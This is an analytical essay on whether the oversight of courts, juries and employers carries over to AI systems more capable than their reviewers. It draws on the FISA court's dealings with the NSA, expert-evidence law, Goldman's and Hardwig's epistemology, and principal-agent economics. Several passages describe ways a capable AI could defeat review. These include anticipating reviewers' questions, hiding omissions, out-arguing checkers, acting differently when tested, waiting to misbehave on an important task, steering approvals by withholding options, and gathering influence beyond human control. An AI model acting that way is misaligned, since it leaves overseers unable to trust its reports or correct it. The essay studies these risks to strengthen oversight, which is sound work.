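# Can Lessons from Human Oversight Apply to an AI Far More Capable Than Its Reviewers?

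## Why reviewers depend on the parties they review

Oversight means judging what someone else does with a task or authority, and correcting or stopping them where necessary. Courts oversee intelligence agencies, boards oversee managers, and companies and governments now try to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software and take actions on the internet. The party that holds the task is the delegate. In AI oversight, the delegate is usually an agent, a model that acts towards a goal over many steps. The reviewer is the person or body that must judge the delegate's conduct and can approve, correct or stop it.

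A reviewer usually learns most of what it knows about the delegate from the delegate. This condition, called information dependence, is far older than AI, and human institutions have found partial remedies for it. It is harder to say whether those remedies still work on an AI that is much better than its reviewers at the work they review. An American court's dealings with a spy agency illustrate most of the problem and several of the remedies.

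### The surveillance court and the NSA

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a special court of sitting federal judges to rule on government requests for surveillance. In May 2006 the court allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect American telephone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. Nearly all of them concerned people whom nobody was investigating, which would normally have been reason enough to refuse. The court agreed because officials swore that the records were vital to counterterrorism and because the NSA proposed strict rules for using them. The central rule was that analysts could search the archive only with a phone number for which there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a terrorist organisation.

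About every ninety days the NSA asked for a renewal and reported on how it was applying the rules. Its first report, in August 2006, described an "alert list" of 3,980 numbers that a computer compared each day with the incoming records. The NSA wrote that every foreign number on the list had met the suspicion standard. The claim was false, and the NSA repeated it in similar form in every later report. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) reports that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009 had met the standard.

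The court could question officials under oath, and at a hearing in August 2006 the judge asked the NSA's witness to affirm that the first report was true and accurate. It could also demand more detail. *Court* (Leonnig, 2013), a Washington Post article, reports that the court's judges had at times asked to inspect operations at NSA headquarters. But the court had five lawyers to go through reports of violations and could not investigate any of them. Its chief judge, Reggie Walton, told the newspaper that it was "forced to rely upon the accuracy" of what it received. A more careful witness might not have helped. The NSA later conceded that no single person there had a complete technical understanding of the system. The agency lawyer who drafted the 2006 report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was true, and nobody corrected it.

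Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division found the error after a briefing at the NSA on 9 January 2009, where the alert list was one of several subjects. They e-mailed the same day to ask whether they had understood it correctly, according to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009). The NSA confirmed most of their understanding on 14 January, and the department notified the court the next day. By then the daily comparisons had been running for more than two and a half years.

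The government argued that it was already fixing the problem and that the court did not need to do more. Walton rejected this argument. NSA staff had supposedly believed that the suspicion rule covered only "archived" records and not records still arriving, an interpretation he said "strains credulity". In another violation, 31 analysts had unknowingly searched the records over five days in April 2008, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had vetted. An internal review had also just found a second automated tool that broke the same rule.

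On 2 March 2009, Walton let the collection continue but barred the NSA from searching the records for intelligence without case-by-case court approval, except to counter imminent threats to life. To regain ordinary access, the government had to file the results of its internal review, defend the programme's value under oath, and supply an affidavit stating that its technical fixes had passed testing.

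Something similar happened two years later under Section 702, a part of FISA that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The court had approved the NSA's interception of internet traffic in transit on the understanding that it took in single messages to, from or about a target. On 2 May 2011 the government disclosed by letter that the equipment captured whole "transactions". A transaction could bundle many messages, including messages between people inside the United States who had nothing to do with any target.

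The court then did about as much as a reviewer in its position can do. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011, it sent written questions and follow-ups, met officials and held a hearing. In response, NSA staff examined by hand a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions the agency had collected in six months. The sample implied that the NSA collected between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles a year that contained at least one purely domestic message.

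The staff had not looked for domestic messages among transactions that held only one message. When the court asked about these, the NSA argued that the rate should be no higher than among the bundles but gave no estimate, so the court made its own. Ten of the 5,081 bundles in the sample, or 0.197%, had contained a domestic message. Applying that rate to roughly 11.9 million single-message transactions gave about 23,000 domestic messages in half a year, or perhaps 46,000 a year.

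Judge John Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. He gave it 30 days to correct the deficiencies or stop the offending part of the collection. The government corrected them. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of September 2012, the NSA restricted access to the riskiest material, had specially trained analysts screen it, cut the default retention period from five years to two, and purged what it could identify of the earlier collection.

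### Selections, sanctions and second sources

In both cases, the judges saw only a selection of facts about the programme, chosen and worded by people inside the agency. Such a selection can mislead even if nobody intends it to. The government blamed the 2009 errors on misunderstanding, and Walton, though sceptical, ruled "regardless of what factors contributed" to them. The court would have received the same report whether the cause was confusion or deceit.

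Between 2006 and 2009, the court's review of the alert list was nominal, meaning that its verdict would have been much the same whether the delegate's conduct was good or bad. The judges may well have read every report with care, but they would have granted a renewal based on those reports whether or not the software obeyed the rule. Reviewers need deliberate tests to notice that their own review is nominal.

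Reviewers try to make up for what they cannot see by punishing false accounts. Walton took away access to the records. Bates pointed to a provision of FISA that makes it a crime to use information knowingly obtained through unauthorised surveillance, and by April 2012 the NSA had decided on its purge. But sanctions reach only the violations that come to light, and these came to light because the government reported them. A commentator at Lawfare noticed that Bates's wording credits the government for the disclosure while condemning what it disclosed. A judge has reason to be careful about this, because the government will presumably disclose less if disclosure reliably leads to punishment.

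The other remedy is an independent channel, a source of information about the delegate whose content the delegate does not control. The Justice Department lawyers of January 2009 were a partial example. They worked for the same government as the NSA and learned about the alert list from it, but they chose their own question and knew what the court had ordered.

Ten years later, the same division was no help. *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (Collyer, 2019), by the court's presiding judge, responded to reports that FBI staff had given the division false information and withheld facts that hurt their case in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign aide. *Fact-Checking FISA Applications* (Groden, 2021) recounts that the government announced in 2020 that two of those applications rested on false statements and omissions. A second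 source that gets its facts from the delegate adds little when those facts are wrong.

The pattern continued in August 2024, when, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Justice Department overseers learned of an FBI "filtering" tool that let staff search Section 702 data without counting the searches or recording the reasons for them. The FBI had reported fewer searches for Americans' communications that year, but its figure left out searches made with the tool. Outside advisers to the court must now take part in every annual Section 702 proceeding, as staff of the federal privacy board PCLOB noted in 2026. The judges therefore hear an independent argument, though the advisers still depend on others for most of their facts.

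People further from the agency know even less. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, while surveillance continued under an authorisation the court had issued in March. In that ruling, the judge also objected to agencies' search tools. The American Prospect (2026) pointed out that the public knows this only because The New York Times reported it. The privacy group EPIC has sued to obtain the opinion, and Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that withholding it breaks the law.

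Sanctions and second sources both require somebody who can recognise a false account. The lawyers at the 2009 briefing could do so because they knew the suspicion rule, understood the description of the list, and saw that the list as described was inconsistent with the rule.

### Oversight and control

If a reviewer could make bad conduct impossible, nobody would have to rely on reports. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls this control and distinguishes it from oversight. Control acts before or during operation to prevent failures, as when software rejects a search on an unapproved phone number. Oversight works after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them and create incentives against future ones. The two overlap in practice, since an alarm is of little use unless someone can act on it.

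Control needs either limits set in advance or a person who can judge in real time, and it is only possible over a system that its designers understand and that gives them enough feedback. The basic requirement for oversight is the ability to detect failure. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an audit of logs, which works only if the auditors can tell from the logs what happened. They also warn about the "human in the loop" whose job is to approve a decision the machine has in effect already made, which makes an automated process look like human judgement.

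The NSA case suggests that reviewers who rely on control still depend on the reviewed party for information, because they have to find out whether the control works. After the April 2008 searches, the agency changed its software so that analysts had to deliberately switch on access to the phone records. One analyst never installed the new version. Two others searched with 280 unvetted numbers after the change was fully in place. The court again learned of these failures from government filings, so Walton wanted evidence that the next fix worked before he would count it as a fix.

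### The company and the model

AI oversight involves two delegates, the company that builds a model and the model itself, and discussions often conflate them. Regulators, courts and outside auditors review the company. The company and whoever deploys the model are the model's main reviewers.

In the surveillance case, the court oversaw the NSA, which in turn had to supervise its own software without fully understanding it. As a result, officials gave the court a false report that they may have believed. An AI company could likewise send a regulator a false safety report that it sincerely believed. Unlike a list of phone numbers, though, a capable model might have helped cause that mistaken belief.

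Remedies that work at one layer may be useless at the other. Fines and subpoenas work on companies, which have money to lose and staff who can testify, but it is much less clear what would penalize a model. However, a company can record every command its model runs, give the same model the same task again, and retrain it, and no court has these powers over an agency.

Whether a source is independent also depends on which delegate is under review. Logs that the model cannot alter give the company's engineers information that is independent of the model. A regulator who receives the same logs from the company still depends on the company to choose what to send. A whistleblower on the company's staff is independent of management, but cannot provide independent information about the model if everything they know about its work comes from the model's own summaries.

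### An uneven gap, and three assumptions

The capability gap is how far the delegate exceeds the reviewer at a given task. When both are people, each is usually better than the other at some tasks. The NSA knew far more about its databases than the judges did, but less about what the judges' orders meant.

The unevenness is extreme with AI. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The startup's research system, running a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Experts had failed to find the proof for years, but they could follow it once it was found, and a proof-checking program certified it.

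*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real paid freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's result is judged at least as good as a human professional's, so the professional still did better on more than half. But when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the index, the best agent scored only 2.5%, so a reviewer who could spot a model's weak work a year ago should not count on spotting it now. Whether people can still check an AI's work depends on the task and the date, and a reviewer may not know whether a particular piece of work is one they can check.

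What worked on the NSA worked because three things were true of it, and a sufficiently capable AI puts each of them in doubt.

**The delegate cannot fully predict the reviewer.** The people at the January 2009 briefing need not have foreseen the e-mail that followed. A delegate that could predict which questions each remark would prompt could give an entirely accurate briefing that raised no questions.

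**The delegate's choice of what to reveal leaves evidence.** The NSA's written procedures from May 2006 indicated, on a close reading, that the alert list mixed approved and unapproved numbers. Anyone who compared the procedures with the reports to the court could see the contradiction. An omission is much harder to find if the delegate has kept the rest of the record consistent with it.

**The reviewer, or someone helping the reviewer, can check the substance.** Bates's court could not read 13 million transactions, but it understood what a sample was, saw that the NSA had left part of the question unanswered, and could do the multiplication. It could not have checked an argument that no judge, clerk or outside expert could follow.

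These assumptions can fail separately. A model might predict its reviewers very well but be unable to alter the server logs, or it might be fully candid about work that nobody else can assess. A remedy that relies on only one of the assumptions can still work if the other two fail.

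## How laypeople have overseen experts

Juries often have to decide cases on evidence that no juror can check. If the question is whether arsenic killed a man or why a bridge fell, each side calls an expert, the experts disagree, and jurors who know no toxicology or engineering must decide which one to believe. This is one of the closest human parallels to overseeing a more capable AI, and lawyers and philosophers have argued for more than a century about how well it can work.

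In a 1901 law review article, Learned Hand, later one of the best-known American judges, asked how a jury can judge between two statements that both rest on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own" (quoted in Saks 2023, *Expert Evidence*). Jurors need the expert because they cannot judge the matter themselves. Hand concluded that only a tribunal of trained specialists could test what the experts said. Earlier courts had sometimes come close to that by choosing jurors who knew the trade or by asking skilled people to advise the judge. Hand thought the newer practice of having experts testify before the jury was an anomaly.

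Courts still let laypeople judge expert testimony, but with safeguards. Experts testify under oath, the other side can cross-examine them and call its own expert, and American federal judges may appoint an expert who works for neither side. The drafters of that rule thought the possibility of such an appointment would be enough to make the parties' experts more careful. Except for the oath, these safeguards work best when someone else is available who knows about as much as the expert. Saks observes that when only one side has access to a kind of expertise, the situation is worse but looks better because nobody disagrees. A company whose AI outperforms every specialist it could hire would be in the same situation.

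### Bazelon and Leventhal on lead in petrol

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), judges of the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed about what a reviewer without technical training should try to do. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979. The law allowed this if emissions from a fuel additive "will endanger the public health or welfare". Refiners and makers of lead additives sued.

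A three-judge panel reviewed the medical evidence and struck down the EPA's rules on lead in gasoline as arbitrary and capricious in January 1975, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975). The full court vacated that ruling seven weeks later, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975). In 1976 it upheld the rules over four dissents.

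The majority went through the studies one by one in answering the panel. In one experiment, volunteer prisoners breathed air with a high concentration of lead for 18 weeks, and the lead in their blood almost doubled. The companies objected that it had still not reached the accepted warning level. The majority replied that the companies were in effect complaining that the experiment had ended before it poisoned anyone. A judge can see the flaw in that objection without knowing toxicology, but it was harder to say how much weight to give a study of London taxi drivers, which found no significant difference in blood lead between day-shift and night-shift drivers. The majority accepted the EPA's reasons for discounting it. The main dissent found the evidence as a whole speculative, and pointed out that every other government department asked about the EPA's earlier health papers had criticised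 them.

Chief Judge David Bazelon voted to uphold the rules but warned his colleagues against answering the panel with their own analysis of the science. He called scientific review by "technically illiterate judges" "dangerously unreliable", because judges on either side can weigh a study in ways that sound plausible but are too simple. He wanted courts to focus on procedure by requiring an agency to organise its evidence, disclose when each study arrived and when outsiders could comment on it, and give reasons that scientists and the public can examine. He thought a court could still strike down an irrational decision, but should be more hesitant the less it understood.

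Judge Harold Leventhal thought this came close to giving up. Courts let Congress give agencies broad powers because judges are supposed to check that the agencies use them rationally, which judges cannot do "in a vacuum of understanding". Judges learn enough technology to decide patent cases, and here they needed only enough to orient themselves, since they would uphold any rational decision, even one they would not have made. Leventhal thought studying the evidence was part of the panel's job, but that it went wrong by substituting its own scientific judgment for the agency's. He preferred no review at all to "a charade" that gave the court's approval without its substance, which is a fair description of nominal review.

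Hindsight partly supports Bazelon. The legal scholar McGarity calls the removal of lead from petrol a striking example of the virtues of environmental regulation, so the panel's close reading of the science led it to the wrong result. But the majority read the same studies and reached the right result. The procedure was also hard to review. Bazelon complained that the EPA's record was so unclear that the court had to infer what steps the agency had taken.

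A company can easily copy much of Bazelon's remedy by requiring its AI to log its actions, cite its evidence and state its reasons. But Bazelon expected outside scientists to read the agency's reasons and object to the bad ones, and Leventhal expected judges to find somebody who could teach them the basics. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (1994) later tried to supply some of that teaching, after conceding that courts "may not be competent" to decide when experts conflict on complicated and unfamiliar issues. Both approaches fail if an AI's work is beyond every human specialist, because nobody is then competent to judge its published reasons and only an AI could teach its reviewers.

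### Believing what one cannot check

Most people routinely rely on experts, and Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that this can be rational. In his view, if an expert has good reasons to believe something and a layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has them, the layperson's belief is rational too. This holds even if the layperson has not done the research, could not do or assess it, and might not understand it. If this were wrong, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

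Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concluded that a layperson should normally defer to an expert, because the layperson can raise objections but only the expert and the expert's colleagues can judge whether those objections are any good. The main exception is that a layperson may refuse to defer on the ground that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thought such suspicions mattered less among peers, because peers can test an argument on its merits and will detect a colleague's bias.

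A layperson's trust in an expert depends on other experts who would catch that expert's mistakes or dishonesty. When experts rely on others in turn, someone at the end of the chain must also have the evidence. If a board relies on its engineers, and the engineers rely on an AI whose reasoning they cannot follow, only the AI has the evidence, and no human expert is in a position to catch its mistakes or dishonesty.

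Hardwig maintained that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. Almassi rejects that claim in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. For a reviewer, the more practical question is what counts as a good reason to trust an expert. Goldman (2001) gives the standard list in *Experts*. He imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no usable opinion on their subject. The novice can consider the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and other appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

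An AI's reviewer is often worse off than this novice, because there may be only one expert in the room.

### Arguments, agreement and credentials

Goldman divides experts' statements into esoteric ones, whose truth only experts can assess, and exoteric ones, which a novice can check. The companies' complaint about the prisoners was largely exoteric, so lay judges could assess it. For esoteric statements, a novice can watch the experts argue. If one expert can rebut everything the other offers, and the other can rebut nothing in return, the first probably knows more. Goldman considers this sign useful but inconclusive. He trusts quick, smooth answers even less, because coaching can produce them.

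This works among people to the extent that arguing well about a subject requires knowing it. A sufficiently capable AI could out-argue a novice for either side of most questions. It would then be about equally likely to win whether it was right or wrong, and the novice would learn nothing from the result. Today's systems already benefit from a milder version of this effect. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies personnel security practices to AI, warns that a language model's eloquence and confident tone lead people to overestimate its competence. A capability gap therefore weakens argument more than the other four kinds of evidence, unless an opponent of similar ability is arguing the other side. The exoteric parts of an argument, which a novice can check, are still worth checking, although a delegate that knows which parts those are will presumably take care to get them right.

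Agreement among experts seems safer, but Goldman shows that it can be worth nothing. Take a claim H and two experts, X and Y. The strength of X's belief as evidence is the chance that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false. When Y agrees, the novice multiplies this by a second ratio, the chance that Y would join X if H were true, divided by the chance that Y would join X if H were false:

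P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H) × P(Y believes H | X does, H) / P(Y believes H | X does, not H)

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both chances in the second ratio are 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Y's agreement also adds no evidence if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether X is right or wrong.

A made-up example shows how much depends on this. Suppose X believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the novice starts at even odds on H. If X endorses H, its probability rises to 80%. Agreement from an equally reliable and fully independent Y raises it to 94%. Agreement from a copy of X leaves it at 80%, and agreement from a close relative that shares 95% of X's correct beliefs and 90% of its mistaken ones raises it to only 81%.

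From 1923, many American courts decided whether to admit evidence from a new scientific technique by asking whether the technique was generally accepted in its field, without settling who belonged to the field. Saks reports that judges admitted voiceprint evidence, which identifies speakers from recordings, whenever they consulted only voiceprint examiners, and excluded it whenever they also consulted acoustical engineers, linguists and statisticians.

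Asking more copies of a model whether the first copy is right draws on an even narrower group than asking only voiceprint examiners. Models from different companies may also share errors, because they learn from much of the same material. But the reviewer of an AI has one advantage over Goldman's novice, who can rarely find out how much one expert borrowed from another. The company's records show which answers came from the same model and which models it trained on another's output, so the reviewer can at least avoid counting one opinion several times.

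Making the opinions more independent is harder. According to Goldman, a second expert adds something by reaching the conclusion separately, such as through a new experiment, or by examining the first expert's reasons critically enough that they would have rejected bad ones. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, similarly argues that experts should judge the evidence for themselves, even if laypeople should not. A second copy of an AI that repeats a measurement can catch a slip in the first one, but it will probably miss a flaw in the method if both copies have the same blind spot.

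Credentials mostly reflect agreement among experts. A medical school awards a degree when its examiners think the student has mastered the methods and facts they regard as fundamental, so a patient who relies on the degree is relying on the judgment of other doctors. But examiners can certify only what they are able to mark. Human specialists can test an AI on the parts of medicine they know, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that it is right about treatments they could not have devised or assessed.

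Reviewers can also accept a method because earlier reviewers did, even if none of them checked whether it works. In 1999 the Kentucky Supreme Court allowed testimony from experts who compared hairs under a microscope, because five earlier Kentucky decisions had allowed it. Saks found that none of the five had analysed whether the method worked. An FBI study later found that more than 98% of the reports and testimony by the government's hair examiners had overstated their conclusions. Something similar could happen if a company approves each new model mainly because it resembles the last one it approved.

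Reviewers might ask another AI to do the appraising, but its judgments may be inconsistent. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports experiments from mid-2024 in which language models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When the same models saw how both had performed and had to choose one to rely on, they tended to pick the algorithm, even where the humans had done better. Smaller models were more prone to this, which is a drawback for a reviewer who wants to use a small, well-understood model to appraise a larger one.

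### Interests and biases

An expert's interests are among the easier things for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Saks reports an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic experts to review the same case files and told each one, at random, that one side or the other had hired them, so that the choice of expert could not explain any bias. The experts' opinions leaned towards the side they were told had hired them, although nobody had asked them to favour it.

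An AI has no salary or reputation to protect in the ordinary sense, and *I'm Sorry Dave* notes that benign intentions are less clear-cut for AI than for people. The company clearly has an interest in selling the model. The model's own leanings depend on its training, and a reviewer cannot look them up in a register of interests.

But a reviewer can repeat the experiment on the 108 experts with the AI model itself. The reviewer can give the same file to many copies of the model and change one detail, such as which party the model works for or whether an unfavourable finding would lead the company to replace it. If the conclusions change with that detail, the model is biased, and the reviewer can tell this without understanding the file or knowing the correct conclusion. A capability gap therefore weakens evidence about interests less than it weakens arguments or credentials.

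A reviewer can test a model for bias by changing a detail of the case and checking whether the model's conclusions change, but this reveals only bias that varies with that detail. A model that overstates its conclusions for every client, as the FBI's hair examiners did, would pass. A model that recognises the test may also hide its bias.

### Track records on outcomes anyone can observe

Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence, and it is also the evidence that holds up best when the expert is far more capable than the novice. Goldman argues that a novice can check some past answers without having the expertise, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can tell whether it is true) at one time and exoteric (novices can tell too) at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130,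 but on that day anyone there can look up and see whether it happens. A person who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something, even if nobody else can follow the method.

The owner of a broken air conditioner may have no idea how to fix it but can tell whether it runs after an expert has worked on it. If the expert had to choose among thousands of possible repairs, success is unlikely to be luck. Experts who have proved themselves this way can then vouch for others, so a few good records can support trust in many people.

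A capability gap does little to weaken the evidence from a prediction's outcome, because the reviewer only has to observe what happened. If a model predicts an eclipse for the wrong date, neither a persuasive argument nor the agreement of a thousand copies will make the eclipse happen that day. The outcome is therefore independent evidence, unless the reviewer learns it from the expert or model that made the prediction.

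*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that predictive accuracy does not make an AI system a genuine expert, and rejects the view that people are obliged to rely on a system because it is accurate. A reviewer can accept both claims and still use the system's track record, since the reviewer needs to know how often the system is right about a given kind of question. A more serious objection is that novices often cannot get a track record. Goldman admits that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how a witness performed in the past, and *the emergent basis of expert trust* argues more generally that his strategies require background information that novices do not always have. An AI's reviewer has an advantage here, because a company can keep every answer its model gives and score each one when the result is known.

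An expert's track record has to measure how often the expert is right. Nineteenth-century American courts often accepted people as experts if they had prospered by selling their skill, and Saks points out that sellers of snake oil prospered too. Arson investigators relied for decades on nearly two dozen signs that somebody had set a fire deliberately. When researchers tested the signs, they found that the signs could not distinguish deliberate fires from accidental ones. Winning convictions had shown only that the investigators could persuade juries. Sales figures and user ratings are the same sort of record for an AI, and a more persuasive model will tend to do better on them whether or not it is right more often.

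The delegate should not choose which results count, because a forecaster who publishes only safe predictions will look more skilled than they are. The reviewer can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance, counting every answer, and keeping a separate record for each version of the model and each kind of task.

Even then, the record supports conclusions only about conditions like those that produced it. If a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it, its record on tests is weak evidence of how it does ordinary work, so some of the results should come from real tasks that the model had no reason to think anyone would check. A long record can also miss rare failures, since a delegate that fails once in a hundred tasks still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 300 in a row without a failure. A delegate that behaves well on small tasks while waiting to misbehave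 on an important one will have a perfect record until then. *I'm Sorry Dave* points out that users are more likely to over-trust a model that is usually right than one that is obviously unreliable, so people may check such a delegate less as its record grows.

Some harm also falls outside what the reviewer measures. When refiners phased out lead, many replaced it with an additive called MTBE. McGarity describes how MTBE helped states meet their air-quality standards, which anyone with the right instruments could confirm. During the same years, it was seeping into the groundwater that supplied cities across the country.

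## Whether a more capable agent is harder to delegate to

Patients and jurors rely on experts because experts know more, and usually benefit even when they cannot check the experts' work. The economist Robin Hanson expects the same of AI. Economists have long studied delegation as the "principal-agent problem", in which a principal hands a task to an agent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson argued that nothing in this research suggests that delegation turns disastrous when the agent becomes much more capable.

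### Hanson's case

Hanson was replying to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described how AI might slowly go wrong. Christiano expects AI to be very good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, such as profits or few complaints to the police. Companies and police forces would then do better on these measures while serving people worse. Some AI systems would also seek influence, until people could no longer regain control.

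Hanson treated this as a prediction about agency rents. An agency rent is what a delegate gains, beyond the pay it would accept, because the person it acts for cannot see everything it knows and does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) shows with an example where such a rent comes from. A mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner expects to earn $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a good find, the miner works hard, and the owner expects to earn about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

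Suppose the miner would make the effort for $33 if the owner could watch. Because the owner can't, the miner expects $67 in bonuses, and the extra $33 or so is an agency rent.

Now suppose the miner becomes so skilled that the chance of a good find is 80% without effort and 90% with it. Effort makes so little difference that the owner would have to offer a $333 bonus to get it, which would cost more than it brought in. The owner therefore offers no bonus, and the miner makes no effort. The owner now earns about $117 less than one who could see everything, whereas the gap was $33 before. But the owner's expected profit has risen from $1,433 to $1,700.

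Hanson expects that if people get twice as much done through AI delegates, they will probably lose about twice as much to agency problems and still come out ahead. Christiano's scenario, as Hanson read it, requires losses to outgrow gains by so much that people end up far worse off than before.

Hanson found no support in the literature for the idea that more capable agents are harder to delegate to. Economists usually model the delegate as perfectly rational, and they typically find modest rents. Greater intelligence is not among the many things they have identified that make delegation harder, which include hidden information, hidden actions, noisy evidence about results, delegates who are hard to replace and delegates who can coordinate with one another. Hanson also suspected that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do better with abler ministers. In his view, the burden of proof lies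 with anyone who says that AI is radically different from the delegates economists have studied.

A lot depends on Hanson's qualification that smarter delegates are no worse "all else equal". A more capable AI may be able to hide more, and fewer people will be able to judge its work, so some of the factors on Hanson's list would get worse. Others could improve. A company can copy an AI cheaply, so any one copy is easy to replace, but copies of the same model may also coordinate easily.

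The assumption of perfect rationality also offers limited reassurance, because a model in which every delegate is already perfectly rational cannot show what happens as delegates get smarter. A commenter on a reply to Hanson noted that Hanson's statement about the literature would be just as true if nobody had studied the question.

### Deposed monarchs

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made that reply in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, where he answered the example of the child monarch with historical cases. Richard III, the "protector" of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days.

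But ministers have also deposed many adults, as Armstrong himself said, and a list of deposed children leaves out the children who kept their thrones. Commenters pointed out that the useful figure is how often ministers depose children compared with adults. If the rates are similar, a large gap in ability may not matter much. A higher rate for children would be harder to interpret, because a regent has the child's legal powers as well as more knowledge. Hanson's claim was also about the ministers, so to test it a historian would have to compare child monarchs who had able ministers with those who had dull ones.

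Hanson and Armstrong could both be right. One commenter expected more capable delegates to produce both bigger successes and more damaging failures. Monarchs might then gain on average from more capable ministers, even while more of them lost everything.

Armstrong's more important point was that economists mostly study delegation where courts and rivals punish a delegate who goes too far, so the modest rents in their models partly reflect those punishments. Politics has many examples of delegates who abuse their position when nobody can punish them. Hanson's conclusion therefore applies to AI only if somebody can catch an AI that does the same and do something about it.

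### Principals who know less

In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson checked Hanson's claim about the literature. In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, they report that they searched extensively, consulted several contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could build such models but had rarely asked questions that needed them. Economists who study a gap in rationality usually ask how a sophisticated firm exploits its customers or workers, so the principal is the more rational one.

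Hanson said in an online discussion that models with a less rational principal existed and did not show huge rents. A reader asked for examples, received search links and three papers, and found that all three papers limited the agent's rationality.

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He said it did not, since ordinary rents could make AI systems rich and influential as a group, while people also became richer but controlled a smaller share of the future. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off unless it leads to conflict. Models of delegation measure how much a delegate earns, but not what it does with the money later. As Carlier and Davidson put it, if a worker spends the wages on a gun and shoots the employer, the loss does not count as an agency rent.

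In a different scenario, the disaster happens during the task itself, because the delegate does something the principal never thought of. Most economic models rule this out because they assume the principal knows every action open to the delegate. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson the example of an AI rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide. If the person rewarding it thinks storing carbon is the only way to do this, but a chemical reaction that kills everyone would also work, that person "could end up providing incentives to kill everyone". Garrett thought economists had paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so immediate.

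The mine owner could make a less drastic mistake of this kind. Suppose the miner knows how to "salt" a sample by planting gold in it. An owner who had never heard of salting would offer the same $100 bonus and pay for fake finds, while one who knew about it would have the sample tested before paying.

Carlier and Davidson doubted that economists would learn much by modelling whether a more capable agent is harder to delegate to, because the result depends almost entirely on what the modeller assumes the principal does not know. Hanson disagreed, arguing that real principals are unaware of many things and that models can be useful even when their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions, as with supply and demand. He thought that people who believed unawareness was important should build the models.

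### Models of unawareness

Several economists have since published models of this kind. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) models a principal who must decide which actions to permit. The delegate knows which action suits the circumstances, but always prefers a somewhat "higher" one than the principal would, such as a more expensive product. The delegate also knows of actions the principal has never heard of, and chooses which of them to reveal before the principal decides what to permit.

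Under certain conditions, the delegate does best by hiding the moderate options. Suppose a head office lets a manager buy laptops, and would set a limit of $1,500 if it knew the whole market. The manager mentions only a $1,000 model and an $1,800 model. The office may permit the $1,800 model, because otherwise even staff who need a powerful machine would get the $1,000 one. Without lying, the manager gets approval for a more expensive laptop than a fully informed office would have allowed.

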